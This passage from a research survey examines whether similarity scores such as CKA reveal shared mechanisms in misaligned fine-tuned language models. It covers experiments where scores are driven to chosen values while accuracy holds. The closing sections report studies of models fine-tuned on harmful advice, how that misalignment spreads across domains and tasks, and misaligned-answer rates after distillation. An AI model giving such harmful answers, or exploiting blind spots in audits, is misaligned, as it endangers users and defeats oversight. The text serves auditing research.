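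Sweeney considers two tasks with the same inputs and activations but label sets that do not overlap. Their errors involve different outputs, so training on one task changes the head in directions perpendicular to those for the other. Any score computed from activations alone must be the same for this pair as for a task paired with itself. Therefore, no formula can convert a CKA score into the similarity of the two updates without further assumptions about the errors.

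The proof uses an extreme case and applies only to the head, but Sweeney found the same problem in a language model with its full vocabulary. The tasks' prompts had the same opening text but different label words, so the activations were identical. A method based on activations alone picked the training task that transferred best to a given target task 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a method that also used the errors picked it 66.7% of the time. In less extreme conditions, activations carry some information about updates. On an image model, CKA had a correlation of 0.43 with the similarity of the head's updates, so Sweeney does not claim that CKA is always uninformative about training. But two datasets that produce similar activations in a base model, such as medical and financial questions, could still change that model in unrelated ways.

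## Experiments that change the score or the network on purpose

Proofs about the formulas show which errors are possible. To find out whether trained networks produce them, researchers can change a network or its activations in a known way and check what happens to the score. The score can fall although nothing relevant has changed, and this false alarm might lead an auditor to build two repairs where one would do. It can also stay high although something relevant has changed. This false assurance is more dangerous, because the auditor might then reuse a repair on a model it makes worse, as happened with the medical Olmo fine-tune.

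### Moving activations while a classifier keeps working

The best-known experiments of this kind are by Davari and colleagues, who worked with image networks in 2022. They started with artificial data, drawing 10,000 random points from a cube in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from a cube next to it. They then moved the second cube away and compared the new arrangement with the original. The points within each cube kept their relative positions, and the cubes stayed separate, but linear CKA quickly dropped below 0.2. For these cubes, the limit formula for moving a subset of inputs gives about 0.11.

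CKA can also use a Gaussian measure of similarity, which counts two inputs as similar only if they lie close together. The score from this version also dropped, except when only very near neighbours counted as close. With that setting, the movement doesn't affect the score, but the score is also much less informative in general.

Davari and colleagues found the same thing with real activations. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded its last hidden layer on 10,000 images. A linear classifier fitted to these activations was about 91% accurate. They then moved one class in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to almost 0, even though a single linear classifier could still classify both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one of the 10,000 images also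 lowered CKA substantially, but only when they moved it much farther.

These are clear false alarms by the standard of linear classification. That standard is narrow, though, because the classifier was fitted separately and the network's own output layer might have reacted to the movement. Davari and colleagues also made the changes by hand, so this experiment does not show how often training produces them.

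### Networks that learned different things

Davari and colleagues also compared three networks that had clearly not learned the same thing. One had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, one had memorised random labels for the same images, and one was untrained. In the early layers, CKA between the first network and each of the others was high across five random seeds (the numbers that set a network's random starting weights). But the filters in those layers, the small patterns that the network detects in an image, looked drastically different and were not equally useful for classification.

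The high CKA score is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the networks learned similar features. Early layers stay close to the image itself, and even random filters can preserve much of how images relate to one another. The score may therefore accurately reflect that the three networks arranged the images similarly, but for reasons unrelated to training.

### Training a network toward a chosen score

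Researchers often study a network's architecture using a grid of CKA scores, one for each pair of layers. In a third experiment, Davari and colleagues picked a target grid and trained a network to match it, with a second objective that kept its outputs close to the original network's.

The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly. Its accuracy was 85.5% after training to make CKA similarity high between all its layers, and 85.4% after training to minimise that similarity. Davari and colleagues also produced CKA grids that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. They could give wide networks the grid of a narrow one without much loss of accuracy. The Gaussian version of CKA was nearly as easy to control, although minimising similarity with it reduced accuracy to 84.3%.

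Davari and colleagues did not specify how the network should change its scores. When they plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had become more alike, they found that part of a single class had moved far away from everything else. Training had produced the same kind of movement that they had earlier made by hand.

The experiment shows that a network's CKA scores can be changed to almost any value while its accuracy stays similar. However, similar accuracy does not prove that the original and altered networks respond the same way to each image. The grids also compare layers within one network, whereas an auditor compares two networks.

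Davari and colleagues write that they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA itself, because some of the problematic changes may not occur in many applications. They urge the most caution when the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, as with many downloaded open models. They recommend using several measures together, including ones with simple geometric meanings, such as the Procrustes distance.

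### Dominant images

Nguyen and colleagues found that extreme inputs can control CKA in networks that nobody has manipulated. Very deep or wide image networks often contain long runs of layers whose CKA with one another is close to 1. Most images lay close to the centre along the first principal component of these layers, but a few lay orders of magnitude further out than the median.

These dominant images shared a simple feature. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, they all had blue backgrounds, and in a second network with the same architecture but a different random seed, they had white backgrounds. Plain blue images strongly activated the first network but plain white ones did not, and the reverse was true of the second. In networks trained on microscope images of tissue, the shared feature could be a large dark spot.

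To test whether the dominant images caused the blocks, Nguyen and colleagues left them out and computed linear CKA again. Removing the 10% most dominant images eliminated the blocks in all three training runs of one 164-layer network. In one of the runs, removing 1% was enough. Versions of CKA with other measures of similarity between inputs also produced blocks, though weaker ones, and removing the dominant images eliminated those too.

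The same few images can make a similarity score misleadingly high or misleadingly low. Within one network, they make many layers look nearly identical, whatever those layers do with the other images. Between two networks with different seeds, they can make the layers look very different, because one network responds to blue backgrounds and the other to white ones. A researcher who saw only the low score might conclude that the networks had learned different ways to classify images, when the score mostly reflected which background colour each one responds to.

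Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on the first component. This removed the blocks without reducing accuracy on new images, so these networks did not need the component that dominated CKA to perform well. Starting from a pretrained network also weakened the blocks and made representations more consistent between training runs, which is encouraging for comparisons of fine-tunes that share a base model.

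### Reorganising the units of a digit classifier

A more recent experiment changed what individual units respond to while barely changing the similarity scores. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They added a term to the training objective that pushed units preferring the same digit to respond alike. Units trained this way specialised in one digit, whereas units in an ordinary network respond to several digits to varying degrees.

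To measure this change, they treated each unit as a point whose position depends on how the unit responds to the inputs, so each network gives a cloud of points. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance measures how much the distances within the two clouds still differ after the points are matched to make those distances agree as closely as possible. Bertram and colleagues converted it into a similarity that is 1 for clouds of the same shape. RSA and CKA instead compare how each network arranges the inputs.

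They trained 20 networks of each kind. The first four rows of the table give the average similarity to the ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap between the units that contribute to different digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
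| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The differences in CKA, RSA and Procrustes similarity were not statistically significant, but the differences in the other three scores were. However, when Bertram and colleagues made the extra term five times stronger, CKA fell to 0.936 and RSA to 0.897, while Gromov–Wasserstein similarity fell to 0.284.

It is less clear whether the altered networks use a different mechanism or a different layout of the same one. The fall in Gromov–Wasserstein similarity does not settle this, because the extra training term acted directly on the property the score measures. The overlap between digits does not settle it either, because it is defined unit by unit. If the altered networks' activations were only a rotation of the ordinary networks' activations, with information once spread over many units now in a few, each unit's contribution would change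 even though CKA would stay at 1 and the output layer could undo the rotation exactly.

Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs would be better evidence of a different mechanism, but the blur result is weak. The difference is significant when averaged over the three heaviest of the five blur levels tested, but not at any single level. Bertram and colleagues also did not remove units or swap them between networks. They acknowledge that the extra term changed both the sharpness of the units' responses and the connections between units, and they do not claim that their method identifies causal circuits.

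The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that CKA and RSA can miss a large change in which units carry which information. This matters to an auditor who repairs a model by switching off particular units. It matters less if the auditor instead removes a direction found separately in each model.

### Very large activations in language models

Language models have a counterpart to dominant images. A few of a layer's units have activations many times larger than the rest, and certain tokens, especially the first in a text, produce unusually large activations. Researchers call these activations massive activations and the units outlier dimensions.

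Massive activations can make a simple comparison meaningless. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) averaged the activations over each word's tokens and compared words by cosine similarity. In the models that read text from left to right, almost any two words, even pairs chosen at random, had a cosine of about 1.000 because the first token dominated the average. Cárdenas Piepereit therefore excluded that token. Its activation seems to contain little information about the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once a token has a massive activation, its activations stay highly consistent across later layers, even with diverse inputs.

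The arithmetic is simple. Suppose two activation vectors share one entry of size $C$, and their remaining entries are unrelated and have length $r$ in each vector. Their cosine is then about

$$\frac{C^2}{C^2+r^2}$$

which approaches 1 as $C$ grows. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) uses a similar argument to explain why outlier tokens in image models look alike across different images. For language models, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, measured the average size of each unit's activation in five models. The largest unit was between 32 and 83 times the median. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 2,048 units per layer, it was 47 times the median. If all the other units had the median size, this one unit would raise the cosine between two otherwise unrelated vectors from 0 to about 0.52.

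CKA centers the activations, so a massive activation affects the score only if it varies over the probe set, for instance because only some rows come from first tokens. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that outliers are only moderately dominant after centering. The largest unit accounted for about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five together accounted for about 19%.

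Even a component with 9% of the variance can matter, because CKA weights components by their squared variance. If the other 91% is spread evenly over 100 components, the single component makes up about half of the sum of squared variances that determines the score.

Yang and colleagues found much stronger effects when they compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. CKA between the middle layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter base model and the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.98, but the smaller model scored 24.5 on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the larger one scored 82.9. The CKA scores also did not help to match layers, because layer 6 of the larger model scored as the most similar to each of the smaller model's layers 1 to 15.

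Yang and colleagues then left out the 1% of units with the largest activations, 20 in the smaller model and 25 in the larger. The best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth, and CKA between the last layers was only 0.38. When they used a linear map to give both models' activations the same width, excluding the same units lowered the cosine from 0.88 to 0.29, so much of the apparent agreement had come from those units.

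### What happens after trimming or standardising

One remedy is to leave out the largest units. Another is to standardise every unit to the same mean and variance. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found that standardising removes the artificially high cosines, but the corrected values bunch near zero and become hard to tell apart. Standardising also gives a barely active unit as much influence as a very active one, which may amplify noise.

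Researchers can also use scores that depend on rank order. A common one counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tested 19 text embedding models and showed, by removing the outlier dimensions, that those dimensions caused the gap between cosine and rank-based scores. A neighbour-based score is less sensitive to extreme values, but it doesn't measure how far apart the inputs are.

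None of these remedies is neutral, because the model uses the large activations. According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), they act as scaling factors that help a model adjust its attention to the context. Cárdenas Piepereit found that overwriting the activation at the first position ruined the text the model then generated. So an activation can contain almost no information about the input and still be essential to the model. If fine-tuning changed such an activation, trimming could hide a change that affects behaviour.

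Yang and colleagues' training experiments also suggest that the massive units have some use. They trained the smaller Qwen3 model to imitate the larger one's activations, and expected that leaving out the massive units would help if those units had been interfering with training. Leaving them out instead lowered the final MATH-500 score from 11.3 to 5.6 in one version and from 54.8 to 42.0 in another. An auditor who trims activations would therefore do well to report the similarity score both with and without trimming, since a large gap between the two indicates that a few units determine the result.

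### Raising similarity while performance falls

The same training runs are a language-model counterpart to the experiments with chosen CKA grids. Yang and colleagues studied an existing method that trains a small model only to match a larger model's activations, layer by layer, while the small model writes its own answers to mathematics problems. The small model's score on MATH-500 rose from 25.4 to 46.2 in the first 10 training steps, then fell to 11.3 by the end of training.

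The method optimised a cosine similarity computed after a fixed linear map. This similarity kept rising, from 0.97 to 0.98, while the MATH-500 score fell by about 35 points. The model still imitated the form of a good solution. When asked for the greatest common divisor of 128 and 144, it set out the standard procedure with proper headings, but then divided 128 by 16 and got 1.

The similarity score gave false assurance about a language model here, but it did so because training optimised it directly. A score that nobody has optimised may be more trustworthy. The outcome also depended on how closely the models were related. The method did not cause a collapse with R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, which share an architecture and a lineage, and it raised R1-Distill-1.5B's benchmark score from 83.7 to 87.2. Before training, corresponding layers in these two models had an average CKA of 0.983,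 compared with 0.684 for the two Qwen3 models.

### Untrained and unrelated models as controls

Language models with random weights have learned nothing, so comparing them is a simple way to check whether a high score reflects learning. The published results seem to contradict each other. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found an average CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised models and 0.612 between trained ones, and concludes that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found higher similarity between trained models, with an average of 0.69, than between random ones, with an average of 0.46.

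Much of the disagreement may be because Tang and colleagues used debiased CKA, while Usama and Chang give the standard formula. Usama and Chang used 800 problems. With that many inputs, the approximation for pure noise gives a standard CKA of 0.72 for layers with 2,048 units and 0.84 for layers with 4,096, so small-sample bias alone could produce scores close to those they reported for random models.

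The same bias has caused problems when CKA is used in training. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) describes an attempt to train parts of a small GPT-2 model to match a larger one. Before training, CKA between the small model's random parts and the large model's trained parts was already 0.98, which left almost no room to raise the score.

Cárdenas Piepereit reports an even more extreme reversal for Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, which have different architectures. In the middle layers, CKA was at most 0.015 for the trained models and at least 0.81 for random ones. The share of common nearest neighbours gave the expected order, with 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and about 0.05 for the random ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few very large activation dimensions in the trained models. These could explain the low CKA for the trained models, but the high CKA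 for the random ones could come from small-sample bias, since the comparison used only two dozen pairs of words, few enough for that bias to push CKA close to 1.

Debiasing does not make CKA a reliable test of whether two models are related. Tang and colleagues compared seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Debiased CKA averaged 0.801 between a base model and its own instruction-tuned version and 0.646 between unrelated models, but the two ranges overlapped. For example, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored higher with an unrelated model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base (0.685), than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). If CKA can miss a direct family relationship, it seems unlikely to settle the subtler question of whether one behaviour has the same cause in two models.

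### Which results apply to fine-tunes

Some of these errors are more likely than others when two fine-tunes share a base model. The table sorts them by the mistake they would cause.

| Known change or condition | Likely mistake | Relevance to fine-tunes of one base model |
|---|---|---|
| One class or one input moves far away | False alarm | Possible in principle, untested |
| Networks with different seeds react to different extreme inputs | False alarm | Less likely, because the fine-tunes start from the same weights |
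| Few inputs and many units | False assurance | Applies directly, and debiasing largely corrects it |
| Shared massive activations | False assurance | Likely, because fine-tunes can inherit them |
| Units become specialists | False assurance about units | Untested in deep networks and fine-tunes |
| Training pushes similarity up | False assurance | Seen between different-sized models, but not in the one related pair tested |

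There is fairly direct evidence that models inherit massive activations. Yang and colleagues found that R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B shared 93% of their largest units. Two misaligned fine-tuned models would probably share most of theirs too, so they would look alike for a reason that predates their misalignment. An auditor can reduce the problem by leaving out first tokens and checking whether a few units dominate the score.

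It is harder to judge whether narrow fine-tuning moves one group of inputs far enough to cause a false alarm. A fine-tune might shift activations sharply on requests for medical advice and hardly at all on other prompts, which resembles moving a single class. But Davari and colleagues could move activations as far as they liked, and a brief fine-tune may move them much less. Bertram and colleagues produced their specialist units with a training term designed for that purpose, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

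Some researchers have started to make known changes to language-model training. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses cosine similarity and CKA to compare models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned on deliberately corrupted data. It treats a low CKA score as "definitive evidence" that the relations between inputs have changed. A low score does show this, but the change could be confined to a single group of inputs.

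*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) examined how a change of training objective affected a model's representations. As a control, it also compared two models trained with the same objective and data order but different random seeds, and it attributed a difference to the objective only if it was larger than the difference between those two. An auditor could similarly train the medical fine-tune twice and compare the CKA score between the two copies with the score between the medical and financial fine-tunes. This would correct for everything that the fine-tunes inherit from their base model. But none of the experiments described here gave two fine-tunes the same misaligned behaviour through mechanisms known to differ, so they provide no estimate of how often an auditor using CKA would wrongly judge such a pair to be the same.

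## Do similarity scores track what models do?

Researchers lack pairs of misaligned models with known mechanisms, but they have many ordinary models whose behaviour differs by a measured amount. They can use these to check whether pairs that behave more differently also get lower similarity scores. Klabunde and colleagues write in their 2023 survey that measures of functional and representational similarity cannot generally be expected to correlate. If two models behave differently, and their final layers alone do not explain it, their representations must differ at some layer, but the difference in behaviour does not show which layer that is or which score would detect it.

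### Grading a score by functional differences

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, treat a similarity score like a diagnostic test. The score should be sensitive to changes that alter what a network can do, and specific enough to ignore changes that do not.

They first checked specificity on BERT, an older language model, using copies pretrained from different random seeds. PWCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's activations, failed the test. It rated the seventh layers of two copies as farther apart than the seventh and any other layer within one copy, so it was more sensitive to a change of seed than to even a large change of depth. CKA did better, rating the two seventh layers as closer than layers 7 and 4, or 7 and 10, of one copy.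 The Procrustes distance distinguished a change of layer from a change of seed only when the layers were four or five apart.

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted a BERT layer's principal components, starting with the smallest. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell positive from negative film reviews using what was left. They counted the damage as detectable once the trimmed layer was farther from the original than the same layer usually is between two models trained from different random seeds. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, where the probe was 80% accurate before any deletion and guessing would give 50%.

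| Score | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

The probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time the damage showed up in the CKA score. This happened because CKA weights components by their squared variance, so the small components that contained much of the information about sentiment counted for almost nothing.

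However, the thresholds depend on the baseline. Ding and colleagues compared the damage with the distance between separately pretrained networks. Two fine-tunes of one base model start from identical weights, so the distance between them may be much smaller, and CKA could then detect smaller changes. An auditor would have to measure that distance for the models being compared.

### Fine-tunes with hidden differences

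Ding and colleagues then turned the idea into a benchmark. They collect a set of representations and choose a functional measure $f$, such as accuracy. The representation with the highest $f$ serves as the reference, $A$. For every other representation $B$, they compute the functional difference $|f(A)-f(B)|$ and the distance $d(A,B)$ under the similarity score. They then report the rank correlation between the differences and the distances, which is 1 if both put the representations in the same order.

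| What varied between the BERT models | Functional measure | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe accuracy on film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe accuracy on film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a test with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
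| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on a test with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The third row is the closest to an auditor's problem. It covers 100 fine-tunes of a single pretrained BERT, all trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differing only in their random seed. They performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. Ding and colleagues computed similarity scores using only the ordinary sentences, and these scores still correlated with accuracy on the misleading pairs. So a similarity score can carry information about behaviour that doesn't appear on the inputs used to compute it. This is encouraging for audits, though correlations of around 0.5 are too weak to show whether any particular pair of models behaves alike.

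In the experiment in the last row, Ding and colleagues took ten pretrained copies of a smaller BERT and fine-tuned each with ten seeds. In most layers, no score predicted accuracy on the number test better than chance. The scores did similarly poorly for image networks tested on corrupted photographs, with average correlations of 0.060 for Procrustes and 0.041 for CKA. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models' accuracies may have varied too little, or that it is hard to account for variation from pretraining and fine-tuning at the same time. If the second explanation is right, the scores should work better when all the models are fine-tuned from the same base model.

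A difference in accuracy is also a crude measure of how differently two models behave. Two models that each get 70% of questions right have a difference of zero, even if they fail on different questions.

### A wider benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) runs six tests of 24 similarity scores on models for text, images and graphs (data about linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two tests check whether similarity falls as models' accuracy or individual predictions diverge. Another checks whether neighbouring layers get higher similarity scores than distant ones.

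For the other three tests, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues trained groups of five models and checked whether models from the same group scored as more alike than models from different groups. In one test, the groups differed in how many training labels were random. In another, they differed in how much the models could rely on a planted shortcut, a feature that gave away the correct label. In the third, they differed in how heavily the training inputs were altered.

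No score was best throughout. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes was consistently in the top half. For language models, *ReSi* recommends CKA or a related score called distance correlation. This is a better result for CKA than Ding and colleagues found, perhaps because none of the six tests involves deleting small components.

A similarity score can rank first among 24 and still perform only modestly. For BERT models trained on film reviews, CKA correlated at 0.48 with how similar the models' predictions were, but hardly at all (−0.06) with how similar their accuracy was. Scores based on shared nearest neighbours did slightly better on predictions, with correlations of up to 0.56.

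The shortcut test is the most relevant to misalignment because its models learned the same task from different cues. A metric scores 1 if it rates every same-group pair as more alike than every mixed pair. With three groups of five models, a random ordering would score about 0.29, and less with more groups. On the BERT models, CKA scored 0.38 and Procrustes 0.43, while the best metrics, all based on nearest neighbours, scored 0.64. Yet CKA and several other metrics separated the groups perfectly in the image and graph examples. A metric's results on image networks are therefore a poor guide to whether it can separate language models by the cues they learned.

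Except in its test on neighbouring layers, *ReSi* examines only the last hidden layer of classifiers, and Klabunde, Wald and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a model learns. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) address the same issue in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. Later work cites this paper for the criticism that representational scores do not account for what networks do.

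### Model stitching

Model stitching is a more direct test of function. A researcher connects the first layers of one network (the front model) to the last layers of another (the end model) through a small map, usually linear plus a constant, and trains only that map. If the combination works about as well as the end model did alone, the front layers' output contains the information that the end model's last layers need, in a form that a simple map can convert.

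One successful stitch is not enough. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, point out that any layer's input can be stitched to its output, because the layer itself is a suitable map. The reverse may fail if the layer discards information. They define the similarity from representation $Z_1$ to $Z_2$ as

$$S(Z_1\to Z_2)=\frac{\text{accuracy of the end model on converted } Z_1}{\text{accuracy of the end model on its own } Z_2}$$

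and take the lower of the two directions as the overall score.

The BERT deletion experiment shows how stitching and CKA can disagree. Suppose a researcher stitches the layer that has lost 97% of its components into the probe trained on the full layer. A linear map followed by a linear probe is also a linear probe on the trimmed layer, so the combination should reach at most about 63%, for a score of 63/80, or 0.79. Stitching in the other direction succeeds completely because deleting components is a linear map. The overall score of 0.79 reflects the loss of function, while by CKA the two layers are about as similar as two training seeds.

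CKA can also be low when stitching succeeds. The two networks with duplicated features that Yamins and Nayebi describe have a CKA score near 0, but a linear map would stitch them perfectly in both directions.

Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task that depends only on the input, but not the reverse. Their result doesn't justify inferring shared function from a high CKA score, because their definition of representational similarity is much stricter. It requires both representations to contain exactly the same information about the input. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that a CKA-type score can place an upper bound on the error after stitching, though the bound's usefulness depends on how tight it is for the models in question.

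Stitching also has failures, which tend to make models look more similar than they are. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, build on a 2025 finding by Smith, Mannering and Marcu that networks relying on different visual cues can still be stitched together. They trained one image network on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with an added pixel whose colour revealed the class. The second network was barely better than chance on ordinary photographs. Standard stitching in the deeper layers still gave the two networks a high similarity score, because both networks encoded the class there and the stitching map only had to convert one encoding into the other.

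A second failure occurs when the map learns something that neither network had learned. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched together two networks trained without the coloured pixels, but trained the map on images that contained them. The map learned to use the pixels, which made the networks appear more similar.

They address this by changing the images used to train the map. They start with random noise and adjust it until the front model's layer represents it almost exactly as it represents a real photograph. They then train the map to reproduce the end model's own response to this artificial image. If the two networks rely on different cues, an image that the front model treats as a cat may be meaningless to the end model, and the map cannot reconcile the two responses. With this method, the similarity between the ordinary network and the pixel network fell to chance, and the maps relied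 much less on unfamiliar pixels.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so any lesson for misaligned language models is an inference. The second failure seems especially relevant because if an auditor trained a map on harmful and harmless answers, the map itself might produce the harm. Comparing fine-tunes of one base model avoids this problem, since their units already correspond and an auditor can swap activations between them without training a map.

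### Where a fine-tune changes and where it matters

An auditor may also use similarity scores to compare each layer of a fine-tuned model with the same layer of its base model and find where fine-tuning had its effect. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the layers that change most are the ones that drive the new behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

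They measured change in several ways, including CKA between the base model and the fine-tune at each layer, and the shift in the attention patterns that determine which earlier tokens a head draws on. They measured causal importance by a method called edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection through which one component's output reaches a later component. For each input $x$, they made a corrupted version $x'$ without the information the task requires, for example by masking the words that express sentiment. The importance of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is then

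$$S_{u\to v}=\left|\;\mathbb{E}_x\left\langle \nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x),\; a_v(x)-a_v(x')\right\rangle\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's preference for the correct answer over the strongest wrong one, and $a_v(x)-a_v(x')$ is the change in $v$'s activations when the input to $u$ is corrupted. The product estimates how much the preference would change if only this edge carried the corrupted signal.

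Li, Sen and colleagues checked this approximation with activation patching. Replacing the signals on the 400 highest-ranked edges with signals from the corrupted input reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges.

CKA fell mainly in the last tenth of the layers, to about 0.7–0.9. The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, which were not necessarily the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. Li, Sen and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is "only weakly correlated with causal relevance". They don't report a correlation coefficient or how often the two diverge, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't provide an error rate.

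The weak correlation is also less surprising given what edge attribution measures. It identifies the components that the fine-tuned model needs for its task, including those that already did the same job in the base model, so a layer can be essential without having changed. An auditor wants to know which changes cause the new behaviour.

The same experiments show that overlap between important components is also hard to interpret. In Llama-2-7B, the important edges for restaurant and other business reviews overlapped by only 16.75% with those for film reviews, although both tasks involve classifying sentiment and fine-tuning on the first improved performance on the second by 94.5%. The overlap with a question-answering task was 44.5%, but that task did not benefit. In the other three models, the two sentiment tasks had the greater overlap, as expected. Across pairs of different kinds of task,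 the more the components overlapped, the more performance fell on the task that was not trained. Li, Sen and colleagues prevented some of this loss by freezing the shared components during fine-tuning. Two behaviours can therefore use many of the same components and still interfere with each other.

### The choice of inputs

All these results depend on which inputs the researcher used. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA between 64 image models on 23 datasets. The pairs that scored as most similar on one dataset tended to do so on another, with an average correlation of 0.756, but the scores themselves varied considerably. Models with similar representations also had similar accuracy on datasets limited to one subject, such as flowers. This relation was weak on the more diverse ImageNet,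 where many pairs of highly accurate models had dissimilar representations.

A study of vowels shows how much can depend on a choice that researchers rarely report. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) compared 27 representations of speech in 15 languages to find out how far pretrained speech models outperform simple features calculated directly from the sound. Vowels are useful for this because phoneticians can arrange them by two measured resonances of the vocal tract, without using a model. The study used RSA to score how closely each representation matched this arrangement.

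The data has 28 English vowel categories. With random selections of five, the gap between pretrained models and simple features was 0.0545. But changing which five were compared moved the gap by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times its size, so two researchers using the same models, recordings and score could have reached opposite conclusions. Going from five categories to all 28 moved the gap by only 0.005. Even among selections about as spread out as the vowels of real languages, the choice of categories had an effect twice the size of the gap.

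Rankings were more stable than gaps when the selection of vowels was large enough. The rankings of the 27 representations had an average correlation of 0.926 between two selections of 14 vowels, but 0.539 between two selections of five. Grouping the vowels more coarsely also favoured weak models. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.1225 on average and the six strongest gained 0.0284.

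Khaous and Wisniewski measured the size of the effect for vowels, and we can only infer that something similar would happen with prompts used to study misalignment. They also compared averages over whole categories, whereas a probe set for language models usually has one row per prompt. Still, any similarity score for two fine-tunes depends on the chosen prompts. An auditor could check how much by recomputing the score on many random selections of prompt categories. If the conclusion changes from one selection to the next, it depends more on the prompts than on the models.

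### Comparing misaligned models by what they do

If similarity scores only loosely track what models do, an auditor should also measure behavior directly. For misaligned models, this means finding out which prompts elicit harmful answers from each model and how often. A single overall rate is not enough, because it doesn't show which prompts elicit those answers.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) provide a template for measuring misaligned behaviour in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They distinguish a prompt's domain (its topic) from its task (what the model has to do). They cross three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) to make 12 cells. Each cell has 4,100 training prompts, with harmful and harmless responses, and 400 test prompts. They fine-tuned a model on the harmful responses from one cell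 at a time and tested it on all 12. They counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Misalignment spread more evenly across domains than across tasks. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring would tend to be harmful when tutoring on finance or sport too, but less so when summarising. Misalignment did transfer strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do. Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small model trained on artificial data, where they could vary task and domain similarity separately. Changing the task sharply reduced transfer, even between similar domains.

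Haseeb and Tahir's medical and financial fine-tunes both learned from bad advice, so they differ in domain but share a task. Given Askin and colleagues' results, we would expect the two models' misalignment to spread in similar ways, so finding that it does would be little evidence that they have anything more specific in common. Testing them on different tasks would be more informative than adding more topics.

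Another experiment by Askin and colleagues shows what such a profile can reveal. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B, the students, to match a misaligned teacher's predictions on a fixed set of prompts, with responses from either the teacher or a different misaligned model. The table gives each student's rate of misaligned answers in four cells.

| Teacher misaligned on | Responses from a model misaligned on | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Financial tutoring |
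|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 25.8% | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 26.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 5.8% |
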